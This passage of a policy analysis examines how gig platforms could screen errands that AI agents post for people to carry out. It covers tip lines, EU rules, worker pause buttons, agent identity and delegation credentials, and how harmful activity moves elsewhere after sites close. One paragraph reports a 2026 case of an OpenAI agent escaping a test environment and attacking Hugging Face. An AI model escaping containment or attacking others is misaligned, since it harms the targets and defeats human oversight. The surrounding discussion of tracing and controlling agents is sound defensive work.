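Ukraine runs the largest scheme that resembles worker reporting. At the end of 2024, its security service, the SBU, launched a Telegram chatbot called "Burn the FSB-Man" (the FSB is Russia's Federal Security Service). The SBU says it uses the chatbot to ask which app the recruiter used, what target they proposed, and what phone number or nickname they had. People can answer in a few taps and don't have to decide which crime the recruiter had in mind.

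The SBU had received more than 5,000 reports by April 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025). By February 2026 the total was over 18,000, SBU adviser Olena Semykina said in LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026). Reports came in at a fairly steady rate of about 1,300 a month, with no drop-off after the launch.

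Individual reports have helped. In Ternopil region, a student approached a police officer a few days after a school talk about recruitment. Semykina said the student's report prevented a crime and identified the handler. The SBU has also honoured four other teenagers for reporting recruiters, including three from schools in Cherkasy. But a preliminary search found no figure for the share of chatbot reports that were useful or the number that accused an innocent person.

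The other Ukrainian numbers can't fill this gap. Euromaidan Press credits the chatbot with helping the authorities detain more than 600 people over 18 months, but the chatbot had existed for only about four of those months. In 2025, the SBU recorded 870 acts of sabotage and terrorism and stopped 262 (30%) during preparation. If a different chatbot report had led to each of those 262 stops, about one report in 60 would have stopped an attack. The real share is probably lower because the SBU also has informants and other sources, though a report can be useful without stopping an attack.

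Recruitment has also continued. Russian services recruited 365 Ukrainian minors for sabotage and terrorism between 2024 and 2026, according to SBU figures in InternetUA's *Спецслужби Росії завербували 365 неповнолітніх українців* (2026). The number might have been higher without the campaign, but there is no comparison group to show by how much.

Semykina described callers who pretend to be SBU officers and ask elderly people to track a soldier or put a package under a car. When officers detained one military pensioner, he could not believe he hadn't been working for his own country. A tip line can't easily detect this kind of recruitment, because someone who thinks the security service has hired them has no reason to report the job to it. A requester on a gig platform could make the same claim, so training should tell workers to check it by calling the agency's public number.

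Russia's FSB is unusual in publishing how many of the reports it receives are useful. Its hotlines received almost 147,000 calls in 2025, up 33% from 2024, and it considered almost 16,000 of them significant for investigations, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s FSB Says Tip-Offs Climbed to Almost 150K in 2025* (2026). Charter 97's *Russians Handed Over 150 Thousand Denunciations Against Each Other To The FSB* (2026) gives separate figures for the central and regional lines.

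| Reporting line | Reports | Called significant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBU chatbot, from launch to February 2026 | over 18,000 | unknown | unknown |
| FSB central line, 2025 | 68,785 | 455 | 0.7% |
| FSB regional lines, 2025 | 77,772 | 15,233 | 19.6% |

The share was about 30 times as high on the regional lines as on the central one, so the same agency can get very different results depending on who calls a line, what they call about and how staff classify the calls. A "significant" call isn't necessarily true, because in a country that prosecutes people for opposing a war, the FSB may value a call that denounces a harmless neighbour. These figures are a poor guide to what workers' reports would achieve, but they suggest that even an agency with good reason to advertise success sets aside most of what it receives.

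In September 2025, Germany's BKA and three intelligence agencies launched "Kein Wegwerf-Agent werden" ("Don't become a disposable agent"), a campaign that addresses potential recruits directly and draws attention to recruitment through social media (BKA, 2025). Members of the Bundestag asked the government in 2026 how effective it considered the campaign, but the government is the campaign's sponsor, so its rating would not be independent. A preliminary search found no independent evaluation and no count of the reports the campaign produced. The message may deter someone who is tempted by a dubious offer, but it is less relevant to a courier who has no idea that anything is wrong.

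Courses that teach drivers to recognise human trafficking would be a closer parallel, because a driver also sees only a small part of that crime. The same search found no measured effect of such courses on the number or quality of reports. A platform could measure the effect fairly easily by training a random half of its couriers first and comparing the two halves' reports.

### EU duties on notices and workers' messages

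The Digital Services Act gives workers in the EU a formal way to report a posting. Under Article 16, every hosting provider must let people report content they consider illegal through an easy-to-use electronic system. The person explains why the content is illegal, says where it is, normally gives a name and email address, and confirms they are acting in good faith. The provider must acknowledge the notice, decide on it carefully and objectively, and tell the sender the result.

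This procedure suits a posting that openly offers money for arson but works poorly for a lawful errand, because a request to collect a bag doesn't become illegal content when the bag smells strange. It could also reveal the worker's name to the requester. If the platform removes a posting because of a notice, it may have to tell the requester so, though it should identify the worker only where strictly necessary. A separate safety channel is therefore better for most suspicious errands, provided that staff treat any report of illegal content as a formal notice, whichever channel it comes through.

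A worker's report can trigger the Article 18 duty to report suspected threats to life, which isn't limited to illegal content. If a courier tells support staff that a customer talked about hurting the person at the next address, the company can't wait for its usual complaints process. Support staff therefore need to know which reports to pass on immediately.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires platforms to give workers a private and secure way to contact each other and their representatives. Platforms must not access or monitor those messages. The directive covers platforms that organise the work and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them, so a simple job noticeboard may fall outside it.

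Workers' group chats could help reveal patterns in errands that look harmless one at a time. For example, three workers might discover in a chat that they have all photographed the same woman's front door. The platform can't read the chat, so it learns of the pattern only if one of them reports it. A worker could also misuse the chat to spread a rumour that includes a customer's address. A short reminder to send concerns to the safety team and not to post customers' details would not break the ban on monitoring.

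The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend a worker's account, and gives the worker a right to a written explanation and a review. An EU driver in Rosa's position would at least be entitled to know why the platform had blocked her.

### A pause button with guaranteed pay

A better system could combine features that already exist separately. The worker presses a button that pauses the task. The app asks whether anyone is in danger and, if so, directs the worker to emergency services. Otherwise it asks what the worker saw, with a few choices such as "the item is different" or "the destination changed", and tells them not to open or move anything that worries them. The requester sees only a delay. A trained reviewer then looks at the account's other tasks and decides whether to let the paused task continue, ask the requester a question, keep the task on hold or call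 the police.

A worker who stops a task in good faith gets full pay for it, even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. The stop doesn't lower their completion rate, and the platform removes any bad rating the customer leaves for it. The platform should bear the cost unless the customer has broken the rules, because an honest customer shouldn't pay for a worker's mistake.

The cost would probably be low. The platform in the earlier example has 10 million tasks a month, 10 of which serve an attack. If workers stopped one lawful task in 10,000 and three of the 10 harmful ones, they would stop about 1,000 tasks a month. At an assumed $40 a task, that would cost about $40,000, or less than half a cent for each task on the platform. About one stop in 330 would be correct, compared with one flag in 4,400 for the software filter. These rates are guesses, and the share of harmful tasks that workers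 would recognise is the most uncertain.

A platform may need more staff to review reports quickly than to get through them all. Reviewing 1,000 reports a month at half an hour each takes 500 hours, but keeping one reviewer available day and night takes about 730, or more than four full-time jobs at 40 hours a week. A small marketplace may be unable to afford that, but it could restrict physical errands to hours when a reviewer is on duty or share a review team with other small platforms.

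The guarantee may also attract people who want to be paid for doing nothing. After DoorDash let couriers drop orders that felt unsafe without a penalty, one courier said they had used the option many times in a single night, Bjella reported for the Daily Dot. That option only protected a courier's completion rate, so full pay would be a stronger temptation. If workers stopped ten times as many lawful tasks, the cost would still be about four cents a task. But it would be much harder on the reviewers, who would have 5,000 hours of work a month and find that fewer than one in 3,000 stops was correct.

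Frequent misuse should be easy to notice because, at the assumed rate, an honest worker who does 1,000 tasks a year would stop a lawful one about once a decade. The platform could pay for a worker's first few stops automatically and have a reviewer approve later ones before payment. It should compare how often workers in similar jobs stop tasks, because someone who carries parcels at night may have good reason to stop more often than someone who assembles wardrobes.

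### Biased and malicious reports

Suppose a courier pauses a delivery because the customer has a foreign accent and won't say what is in the box. The reviewer should ask whether the courier saw anything that differed from the order. If not, the reviewer should let the delivery continue, with another courier if necessary, and leave no mark on the customer's account. The accent is not grounds for suspicion, and customers don't owe couriers an explanation of what may be medicine or a birthday present. If the customer had also asked the courier to leave the box in the bushes of a nearby park, the reviewer would have a request to check, regardless of the accent.

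Counting reports would make bias worse. Suppose workers are four times as likely to make an unfounded report about one group of customers as about another. If the reports are independent, a rule that suspends an account after reports on two tasks in a row would wrongly suspend customers in the first group 16 times as often. Reviewers should therefore count separate facts rather than reports. The platform should also check regularly whether unfounded reports are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods or among customers with certain kinds of names.

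A malicious report is harder to recognise, because the person making it can invent a convincing fact. A worker angry about a missing tip could claim that a customer had mentioned a bomb. Letting only the assigned worker use the button would keep out strangers with a grudge. The platform's records would often contradict a false claim about a changed address, but they can't disprove one about a conversation at the door. If a threat to life is credible, the platform may have to tell the police before it can check the story, and it should then say that the claim comes from one person and is unconfirmed. For less serious claims, it should find a second source of evidence before suspending anyone.

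Penalties for false reports should apply only to deliberate lies, because workers will report only if they aren't penalised for honest mistakes. Two existing rules leave honest mistakes unpunished. Taskrabbit prohibits people from "knowingly" giving false information about a safety incident. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms above the size of a small enterprise must warn people who frequently send clearly unfounded notices, then temporarily stop processing their notices.

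A reviewer who takes a report seriously usually needs to speak to the requester or someone who knows them. If an AI agent opened the account with only a name and an email address, the reviewer can stop the task but may have no person to contact.

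## Identity requirements for AI agents and the people behind them

A platform can require an AI agent to identify itself, but "identity" can mean four things. Each gives a reviewer different information, and a platform could require any one without the others.

| Requirement | What the platform learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A label | The requester is an AI agent | Which agent it is and who runs it |
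| A persistent agent identifier | The same agent posted these tasks | Who runs it |
| Proof of delegation | Someone authorised the agent to post tasks like this | Possibly that person's legal name |
| The principal's legal identity | The name of a person or company | Whether they ordered this task, and why |

A stranger could hijack an agent even if the company behind it has proved its legal identity, and a principal could properly authorise an agent while giving the platform only an email address.

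### Labels and posting speed on RentAHuman

In February 2026, RentAHuman had the information to give workers a more accurate label but didn't use it. Its server marked each account by how the requester had logged in, and the requester couldn't choose the mark. Mehta and Deshkumar studied 303 postings, of which 300 were labelled "human", two "other" and one "founder". The postings labelled "human" included all 47 that came through MCP and all 52 that came through the API.

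The paper describes the account "OmegaAI Bot" inconsistently, listing it among the API accounts but elsewhere giving its type as "other". Since only three postings had a label other than "human", at least 96 of the 99 must still have been labeled "human". The field appears to have defaulted to "human", so the labels aren't evidence that anyone lied.

Mehta and Deshkumar recommend showing workers whether a posting came through the website, the API or MCP. This would be easy because the server already has the information, so the requester doesn't need to cooperate. But it wouldn't show whether a person or an agent posted the task, since a person can use an API key and an agent can use the website.

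Posting speed is another clue. The median gap between consecutive postings was 240 seconds for the API and MCP together and 2,021 seconds (about 34 minutes) for the website. The website's median gap was about eight times as long even though it had about twice as many postings over the same 14 days. If both groups had posted at a steady rate, its gaps would have been about half as long as those of the API and MCP.

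These medians combine all the accounts in each group, so some short gaps may come from unrelated accounts posting at about the same time. API and MCP postings were also concentrated in the first three days, which would shorten their gaps. The figures for individual accounts are better evidence. The five busiest API and MCP accounts made 49 of the 99 postings, with median gaps of 28 to 112 seconds. One automated service also told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's computer. A program might insert such an address by mistake, but a person would have no reason to give one to a stranger.

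This is good evidence of automation, but not of autonomy. A person could write 20 jobs in a spreadsheet and use a simple script to upload them in under 10 minutes, without software making any of the decisions. An AI agent could also choose a single errand and post it once, leaving no gap between posts to measure.

Posting speed is even weaker evidence of bad intent. A lettings agency that books 40 flat inspections every Monday would post much faster than someone planning an attack who needed one parcel collected. Even on the website, about one posting in six came less than a minute after the previous one.

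### Who gets verified

RentAHuman's paid verification is a monthly subscription for workers, so it mainly gives requesters information about the people they hire. Workers need similar information about requesters. Mehta and Deshkumar saw a "certified" badge on several problematic postings, which could make a worker trust a requester who was asking for help with fraud.

RentAHuman's checks on agents are unclear. According to the documentation reproduced on Pkg Stats, an agent can register itself but needs verification to create more API keys. The documentation doesn't describe this verification. Open Skill Index lists a stricter rule, that posting requires a linked operator, which may reflect a later change. If so, the change is an improvement, provided that RentAHuman also checks the operator's identity.

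The documentation also describes a persistent identifier. Each installation of the MCP server has a secret key for signing its requests and a matching public key that others can use to check the signature. The agent's identifier comes from the public key, so a stranger can't post under it without stealing the secret key. However, one operator can create several identities, so the 28 identifiers behind the 99 API and MCP postings may belong to fewer than 28 operators.

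Other marketplaces require more. According to Agentalent's *Documentation*, owners who offer AI agents for hire to companies on the site must complete identity verification. Agentalent has a commercial reason to verify owners, because its customers want to know who is behind the agents they hire. On RentAHuman the agents are the customers, so the company presumably has less reason to make them complete an extra step.

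### Identifiers that follow an agent

An identifier issued by one platform doesn't help when an agent moves to another. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID that an agent would show to every service it uses. The ID would contain a unique identifier for one running copy of an AI system, roughly equivalent to one chat session. It would also contain or link to information such as the company running the system and any past incidents. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that plane's maintenance history.

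Chan and colleagues would require IDs only where an AI system can have a large effect on the world. They include crowdwork platforms as an example because an agent can do much more if it can persuade people to act for it.

One of their scenarios resembles the problem on gig platforms. A user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and the agent creates several sub-agents to make the calls. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID, which links back to the original agent, and the police follow the links to the user. On a gig platform, the same links could connect errands that sub-agents posted from separate accounts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the access tokens most services use today can't link an agent's activity across different companies, or a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

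Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police could probably trace the scam calls through internet providers, so IDs might only save time. They also warn that if thieves can copy IDs, investigators who rely on them too heavily may accuse innocent users. They recommend limited trials in which agents without an ID can still use a service, perhaps at a lower rate. A gig platform could follow this advice by letting an unidentified agent post two errands a day instead of 200.

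### How a delegation credential would work

According to JURIST, an agent on RentAHuman usually works for a company or developer, so there is normally somebody who could authorise its tasks. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove this authorisation by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the technology behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google".

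1. The owner signs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token containing information about her.
2. She registers the agent with the provider, and the agent gets a token with its own identifier. The company that supplies the agent could do this automatically.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two tokens and sets limits. For example, the agent may hire couriers within the city for up to $50 a job until Friday. The token can also tell platforms where to check whether she has withdrawn her permission.
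4. The agent sends the tokens to the gig platform along with the task.
5. The platform checks the signatures, the expiry date and whether the permission is still valid. It then compares the task with the limits.

If an agent's owner has authorised only courier work, a $35 job to collect a mixer on Thursday would pass, but a $35 job to photograph somebody's house would fail. The platform could hold the second task and ask the agent's owner about it, which she would probably welcome if someone had hijacked the agent.

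The check works best for limits that software can compare exactly, such as prices, dates and places. South and colleagues argue that instructions in ordinary language are too ambiguous to enforce on their own, but they acknowledge that open-ended tasks are hard to express as a fixed list of permissions. A task's purpose is even harder to express this way, because a permission to collect parcels covers a parcel intended for an attack as well as a harmless one.

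The credential also needn't contain a legal name. South and colleagues would let the delegation rest on anything from an email account to a stronger digital identity. A platform that needs a legal name for certain tasks would have to require the stronger identity.

Many agents now log in as the user they act for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation, because the outside service can't tell the agent from the user. With true delegation, the access token names both. If a bakery owner's agent posted a job, the platform's records would then show that the agent had posted it under her authority, whereas an ordinary login would suggest that she had posted it herself.

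A signed list of an agent's limits could matter in court. Under the law of agency, a principal can be responsible for something their agent did if a reasonable outsider would have thought the agent had permission. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how this applies to AI agents. They mention a case in which Air Canada was held liable for information its chatbot gave a customer, although the airline had denied liability. A signed list would help the bakery owner show that she had never authorised the photographs. It would also make it harder for a principal to blame the agent for a task that was clearly within its limits.

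### Technical standards in 2026

Payment companies are already building parts of this system. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists three protocols for purchases by agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants check which agent they are dealing with, and a protocol from OpenAI and Stripe standardises the checkout. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's approval in a signed "mandate" tied to the contents of the transaction.

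The mandate looks the most useful for gig platforms. If it covered the full text of an errand, an agent that changed the drop-off address would need new approval. But the mandate would only prove that the principal approved the errand, and a malicious principal would approve it too.

*Provable Authority* proposes that, before each transaction, organisations also use software to check the agent's request against the same record of permissions that governs human staff, including limits on total spending. An agent with a $100 budget couldn't exceed it by posting ten $50 errands. This would contain the damage from a faulty or hijacked agent, but spending limits wouldn't stop the many worrying errands that cost very little.

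MCP has also gained an authorisation specification since South and colleagues described it as too limited for managing identity. Google Cloud uses the version dated 28 July 2026 for its remote MCP servers. Depending on the service, an agent can log in to these servers with an identity that Google manages or with an ordinary API key, which on its own proves only that the agent has the key.

Web standards are less settled. One draft published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) argues that websites need cryptographic proof of who is responsible for an automated request, because a program can easily fake the name it gives itself. Another IETF draft, *Solo-Agent-Earn Registration* (2026), would let an "owner-less" agent pay to register as its own principal. A gig platform that accepted this registration would have a persistent identifier for the agent but no person to contact. Anyone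 can submit such drafts, and neither is an agreed standard.

Base's *agent registration*, a public registry run by a blockchain network, is a working example of persistent identifiers. Services can use it to confirm that a request came from a registered agent and to look up the agent's reputation. Reputation is helpful for avoiding requesters who don't pay, but much less so for detecting an attack, since an agent could post many ordinary errands before a harmful one.

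### Disclosure law

Chan and colleagues cite Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The rule would most clearly cover an agent that discusses a job with a worker in a chat. It is less clear whether a written posting counts as direct interaction.

The article places the duty on the provider of the AI system. A gig platform usually isn't the provider of the agents that use it, so it may not be responsible under the article for a false "human" label. Other countries and US states may have their own rules.

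Article 50(1) requires only a label telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues note that someone who knows this may still not know which system it is. A worker would learn that software had hired them and might ask more questions, but would still not have a name to report to the police.

### Tracing an agent without an identifier

Investigators may be able to trace an agent to a customer account at the company that runs its model, even if the agent has shown no identifier. Many agents rely on a model that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs on its own servers, and the company keeps logs for each customer account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes using those logs. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts distinctive text where the agent will read it. The model company then searches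 its logs from around that time for the text and identifies the account that received it.

On a gig platform, the text could be a unique reference code in a reply to the requester. When operators did not interfere, the search found every code the researchers had put into a conversation.

Exact codes can get lost on the way to the model, for example when software transcribes a phone call. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested combinations of topic, tone and writing style. In one test, they added five patterns from a list of 30 to artificial conversations and counted a match if the software found at least three of the five. It matched 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the unmarked ones.

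On a busy service with 10,000 other conversations active at the time, that error rate would produce about 150 false matches. A stricter setting reduced the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. The matches are candidates for staff to check and would be a poor basis for closing an account automatically. The method also performed worse against operators who tried to defeat it, and it can't trace agents whose operators run the model themselves.

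Chocron and colleagues agree that ordinary investigations can solve individual cases, but they worry that each one takes a lot of work across several organisations and that agents could cause incidents faster than investigators can handle them. They describe a 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its test. The source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

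### Whether identity detects anything

Hugging Face detected the attack without knowing whose agent it was. With an identifier, the company would also have known whom to call, which is valuable. A gig platform has a harder problem because a lawful errand doesn't look like an attack, even with a name attached to it.

A missing identity is a poor warning sign on its own. Suppose that 90% of harmful tasks and 5% of lawful ones come from requesters who haven't verified who they are. On the earlier example platform, where 10 of the 10 million monthly tasks serve an attack, unverified requesters would post 9 harmful tasks and about 500,000 lawful ones. Only about one unverified task in 56,000 would be harmful, which is much worse than the text filter's one in 4,400, even though missing verification would be 18 times as common among harmful tasks. A platform could reasonably ask unverified requesters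 for more information, but it shouldn't treat them as suspects.

One way identity can help with detection is by comparing a task with the limits in a delegation credential. This could reveal an agent that has overstepped its limits or been hijacked, even if the task itself looks ordinary. It wouldn't reveal a malicious principal, who would set limits that allowed the task.

Identity requirements can also help reviewers link tasks. In the earlier example, a filter with a 30% chance of catching each of a plot's five errands would flag 1.5 of them on average. If the errands came from five apparently unrelated accounts, a reviewer would see each flagged errand by itself and might clear it. If all five had the same verified principal, the reviewer would find the other four from a single flag. In JURIST's example of three errands that together record someone's daily routine, that link could make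 the pattern obvious.

If a platform had good reason to suspect an errand arranged by an agent with no identifier, the model company could trace the errand to the account behind it and look at what else the agent had been arranging, including on other platforms. The company would still need a flag or a worker's report to start the search.

Deterrence is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can count the attacks that people decided against. It probably works best on a principal who lives where the police can reach them. The handlers in the European sabotage cases mostly worked remotely, and some might not have worried about a name on an account. The clearest benefit is to investigations, because without a verified principal, the hired worker may be the only person the police can identify.

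### Undisclosed agents, borrowed accounts and privacy

All of these requirements work better on people who cooperate. In the 2023 Taskrabbit test, the researchers gave GPT-4 a working account with a false name, so the account would have looked like an ordinary customer's. Requiring agents to disclose themselves gives a platform grounds to act against one that hasn't, but the platform still has to detect that agent by other means.

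People can also lend their accounts or IDs. Chan and colleagues think the risk of lasting damage to the ID's reputation would discourage some lenders. But they expect it to be difficult to stop someone with a valid ID from obtaining something and handing it over, as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor. A platform can ask the account holder to confirm a sensitive task through a contact method already on file. This would catch some stolen accounts, because their real owners don't know about the task, but not a lender who is willing to confirm it.

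Privacy is a stronger objection because it affects everyone. Errands can reveal that someone collects medicine every month or has a child at a particular school. South and colleagues warn that an identity provider could track an agent across all the services it uses. A log of agents' activities could also leak, or a government could demand it.

One way to protect customers' privacy is to give each platform a different pseudonym for the same person. A platform could still link tasks on its own site, but two platforms couldn't tell that they had the same customer. This conflicts with the goal of linking errands across platforms. A reasonable compromise would be for the identity provider to keep the connection secret unless the police had legal authority to request it. This would protect ordinary customers from routine screening while still letting police use the link to investigate a suspected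 plot.

Platforms also don't always need to hold a requester's name. South and colleagues describe credentials that disclose only selected facts, so a requester could prove that a trusted organisation had checked their identity without telling the platform or the worker who they are. The platform would then hold less personal data that could be stolen, but some honest people would still be unable to pass the check.

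### Rules for the task or for the agent

Another objection is that a dangerous errand is equally dangerous whether a person or an AI agent posts it. The recruiters in the European sabotage cases were people, so a rule that applied only to AI agents would have missed them all. Such a rule would also give operators a reason to hide their use of agents, which would make labels less reliable.

This is a good argument against treating agents as suspicious in general, but agents do raise two problems. They can post many errands with little human effort, and there may be nobody who can answer a reviewer's questions. Limiting how many errands an unidentified agent can post addresses the first problem, and a delegation credential with a working contact gives reviewers someone to ask.

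Legal identity checks should depend on the task. If a requester wants a worker to buy a regulated chemical product, the platform should know the name of a responsible person the shop can call, whether a human or an agent wrote the request. For buying flowers, an accurate label and a working email address would probably be enough.

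## Costs to lawful users and movement to unmonitored channels

A platform that required a passport from everyone who ordered flowers would lose many customers and learn almost nothing about attacks. People will disagree about when screening starts to seriously impede lawful use, so a platform should decide what to measure before it begins screening.

| Measure | What to count | Who mainly bears the cost |
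|---|---|---|
| Tasks refused | Lawful tasks that the platform blocks or that requesters abandon because of a check | Requesters |
| Hours of delay | How long held tasks wait, and how many miss their deadline | Requesters and recipients |
| Lost income | Pay for refused or expired tasks, plus unpaid waiting time | Workers |
| People excluded | People who cannot open or keep an account | People with the wrong nationality, bank or papers |
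| Private data | How many people's details the platform collects for checks, and for how long | Everyone checked, including recipients without an account |

Averaging delays across all tasks can make these costs look small. If a platform with 10 million tasks a month holds 40,000 lawful ones for four hours each, the requester of each held task loses half a working day, but the average delay across all tasks is less than a minute. The platform should therefore publish the delay for held tasks separately.

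An estimate of the harm to lawful users should count workers as well as postings. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the median posting on RentAHuman attracted 29 applications, so holding one lawful posting would typically keep 29 people waiting. The median pay was $25 per worker, but more than a third of postings offered less than $10. A passport check may deter a customer who only wants an $8 photograph.

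As a working definition, screening cripples lawful use if it stops more than one lawful task in 1,000 or shuts out a whole group of people. The one-in-1,000 threshold is arbitrary. The condition about groups matters more, because screening could shut out a small group while barely changing the overall share of lawful tasks it stops.

### Excluding whole groups

An Iranian lawyer wrote in JURIST that when he registered for RentAHuman, the site told him bounties were not available in his country. The site cited no law, and he had not yet applied for a task. He argues that compliance software blocks far more than sanctions require, and gives the example of an Iranian student who cannot join a chess website even though no rule forbids it.

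His own case is less clear. American sanctions on Iran are broad and may have prevented a US company from paying him. But he couldn't tell from the message whether the law or the company's caution had excluded him, so he had no decision to challenge. His exclusion also wouldn't appear in a count of refused tasks, because people who can't use a platform never get as far as having a task refused.

Banks have engaged in large-scale "de-risking", the US Treasury's term for restricting or ending business with broad classes of customers instead of managing each customer's risk. According to Orrick's *Treasury announces strategy to address financial institution de-risking* (2023), the customers affected most often include small and medium-sized money service businesses, such as firms that send migrants' wages home. Small customers are vulnerable because a compliance review can cost more than the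 bank earns from them. A gig platform would face the same calculation with a requester who posts two errands a year.

The harm can reach people nobody suspected. In *Broken Relationships*, Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues studied exporters in emerging Europe whose local banks had lost their correspondent accounts, which banks hold at other banks to make international payments. The exporters sold less abroad, especially the smaller ones. Higher sales at home made up only part of the loss, and some exporters closed.

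The number of correspondent banking relationships worldwide fell by about a quarter between 2011 and 2022, according to Bank for International Settlements figures reported by Trade Treasury Payments. Compliance risk doesn't explain the whole fall, because banks also end relationships that earn too little. A World Bank study found that the effects were limited for whole economies but often severe for the banks that lost access, according to the Charity & Security Network. A platform that looked only at its total number of tasks would miss this kind of damage.

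The World Bank also warns that turning customers away could push their payments into unregulated channels, where the authorities see less. Screening on gig platforms could likewise push harmful requests into channels that are monitored less.

### Closed marketplaces and where their users went

Displacement is the movement of harmful activity to another place or method in response to a control. For a gig platform, the displacement rate would be:

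*D* = extra harmful requests elsewhere ÷ harmful requests removed from the platform

*D* is 0 if none of the requests that disappeared from the platform have reappeared elsewhere, and 1 if all of them have. A preliminary search found no measurement of *D* for errands that serve attacks, so the best evidence comes from other online markets.

In spring 2018, the two largest American sites for commercial sex advertising stopped carrying it within two weeks of each other. On 21 March, Congress passed FOSTA-SESTA, which made websites liable for knowingly assisting sex trafficking. Two days later, Craigslist removed its entire US personals section, so people who used it to look for a date lost it too. On 6 April, the Justice Department seized Backpage.

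Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, compared 153 cities by how heavily advertisers in each had used the two sites. By the seventh month, other sites had gained 0.73 advertisements for each one lost, and more than three quarters of the increase was on offshore sites. Zeng and colleagues found no measurable change in trafficking cases, prostitution arrests, rapes or killings of women, though they caution that the trafficking data are poor.

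This is strong evidence of displacement, but the 0.73 figure may overstate how many people moved. The market had split among many sites, so one advertiser might have needed to post on several. The Helsinki Commission, a US government body, instead emphasised an early 62% fall in online sex advertising in North America. Both findings can be right, because advertising fell sharply at first and then recovered.

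The study is also a better test of the closures than of FOSTA. The government seized Backpage five days before FOSTA took effect, following a money laundering indictment. Prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence in only one case by March 2021, according to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Eric Goldman's *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* (2022) nevertheless treats the study as evidence about FOSTA.

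GAO also reports that losing Backpage made police investigations harder, because Backpage had generally answered legal requests, whereas getting evidence from sites abroad could take months or years. According to a 2019 FBI document, the bureau's ability to identify and locate victims and traffickers had fallen significantly. Investigators would similarly lose a useful source of evidence if a gig platform that keeps records and answers police requests banned every kind of task that might conceivably be misused.

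People who depended on the closed sites also reported harm. In a study led by sex workers and run by Hacking//Hustling, 72.5% of online respondents who relied on sex work for income reported more economic instability, and 33.8% reported more violence from clients, according to the Daily Dot. The online survey had only 98 participants and no comparison group. But the crime figures that Zeng and colleagues used cover whole cities, so an increase in violence against a small group could easily go undetected.

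Illegal marketplaces recover even faster. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) used Bitcoin transactions to follow users after 24 unexpected closures. Within five days, the number of users trading on another marketplace was 85% of the number who would normally have returned to the closed one. Total trading volume recovered in nine days on average.

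The median user who moved had traded $3,883, compared with $387 for those who didn't. Closures therefore deterred mostly casual users, and someone planning an attack is more likely to be determined. However, about two thirds of those who moved in the first week chose the same marketplace, usually the one with the most trade. If harmful requests on gig platforms moved as predictably, defenders would know where to look next.

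### Rules that only some sites follow

Since 2023, 25 US states have required pornography websites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked everyone in most of these states, while its two main rivals ignored the laws. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured the effect with browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 people. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the leading sites:

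- 50 were on sites that never complied
- 30 continued because people got around the block
- 10 moved to sites that didn't comply
- 10 stopped.

The block affected only half of the hours, and a fifth of those stopped. Everyone in the panel was an adult, so the ten hours the laws stopped were lawful use. The study doesn't directly measure the laws' intended benefit, which is keeping children away.

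*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) found that searches for the main complying site fell by 51% within three months, while searches for a large site that didn't comply rose by 48%. The two sites started with different numbers of searches, so these changes don't cancel out. Lang and colleagues conclude that total use probably fell. Both studies suggest that a strict rule achieves little if it covers only part of a market.

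Some enforcement reduces the total amount of illegal activity. Zeng and colleagues cite research in which action against individual drug sellers, without closing the sites they used, reduced illegal sales and did not increase traffic elsewhere. Studies of online piracy found that closing one or two sites mostly moved users elsewhere, whereas disrupting many sites led some users to buy legally. These findings are a reason to act against particular requesters on many gig platforms instead of closing a whole category of tasks on one.

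Monitoring can therefore do more than move harmful requests elsewhere. Even if every request moves, the attack can become harder to carry out. A planner who leaves an errand platform loses access to the platform's escrow and to workers who regard collecting a parcel as routine. In a private chat, a stranger's offer of cash looks much more like the offers that Ukraine's security service asks people to report.

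If each person approached has an independent 5% chance of reporting the offer, a planner who needs to approach ten people instead of one raises the chance of at least one report from 5% to 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The search also takes time, during which the police may act on a report.

There are two reasons for caution. If users move to an unmonitored channel, it may keep no records, so the police could get more tips but less evidence to follow up. Studies of whole markets also measure volume, which may not show whether a control prevents an attack that needs only a few errands. A control that removed 90% of harmful requests would work very well against fraud, but the remaining 10% could still include a serious plot.

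### Who should have the duty to check

Voluntary rules are quick to introduce and easy to change. Small platforms can choose checks they can afford, and companies that don't face fines have less reason to exclude whole groups as a precaution. The main objection is that a careful platform can lose customers to less careful rivals, as Pornhub apparently did when its competitors ignored age-verification laws. Voluntary rules are also likely to appeal most to companies that already take the problem seriously.

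A duty limited to large platforms would cover many tasks while regulating few companies, and it would spare small platforms a heavy fixed cost. Keeping one reviewer available day and night takes about 730 hours a month, or $29,000 at an assumed $40 an hour. That is about 0.3 cents per task for a platform with 10 million tasks a month, but $2.90 per task for one with 10,000, or 12% of the price of a $25 errand.

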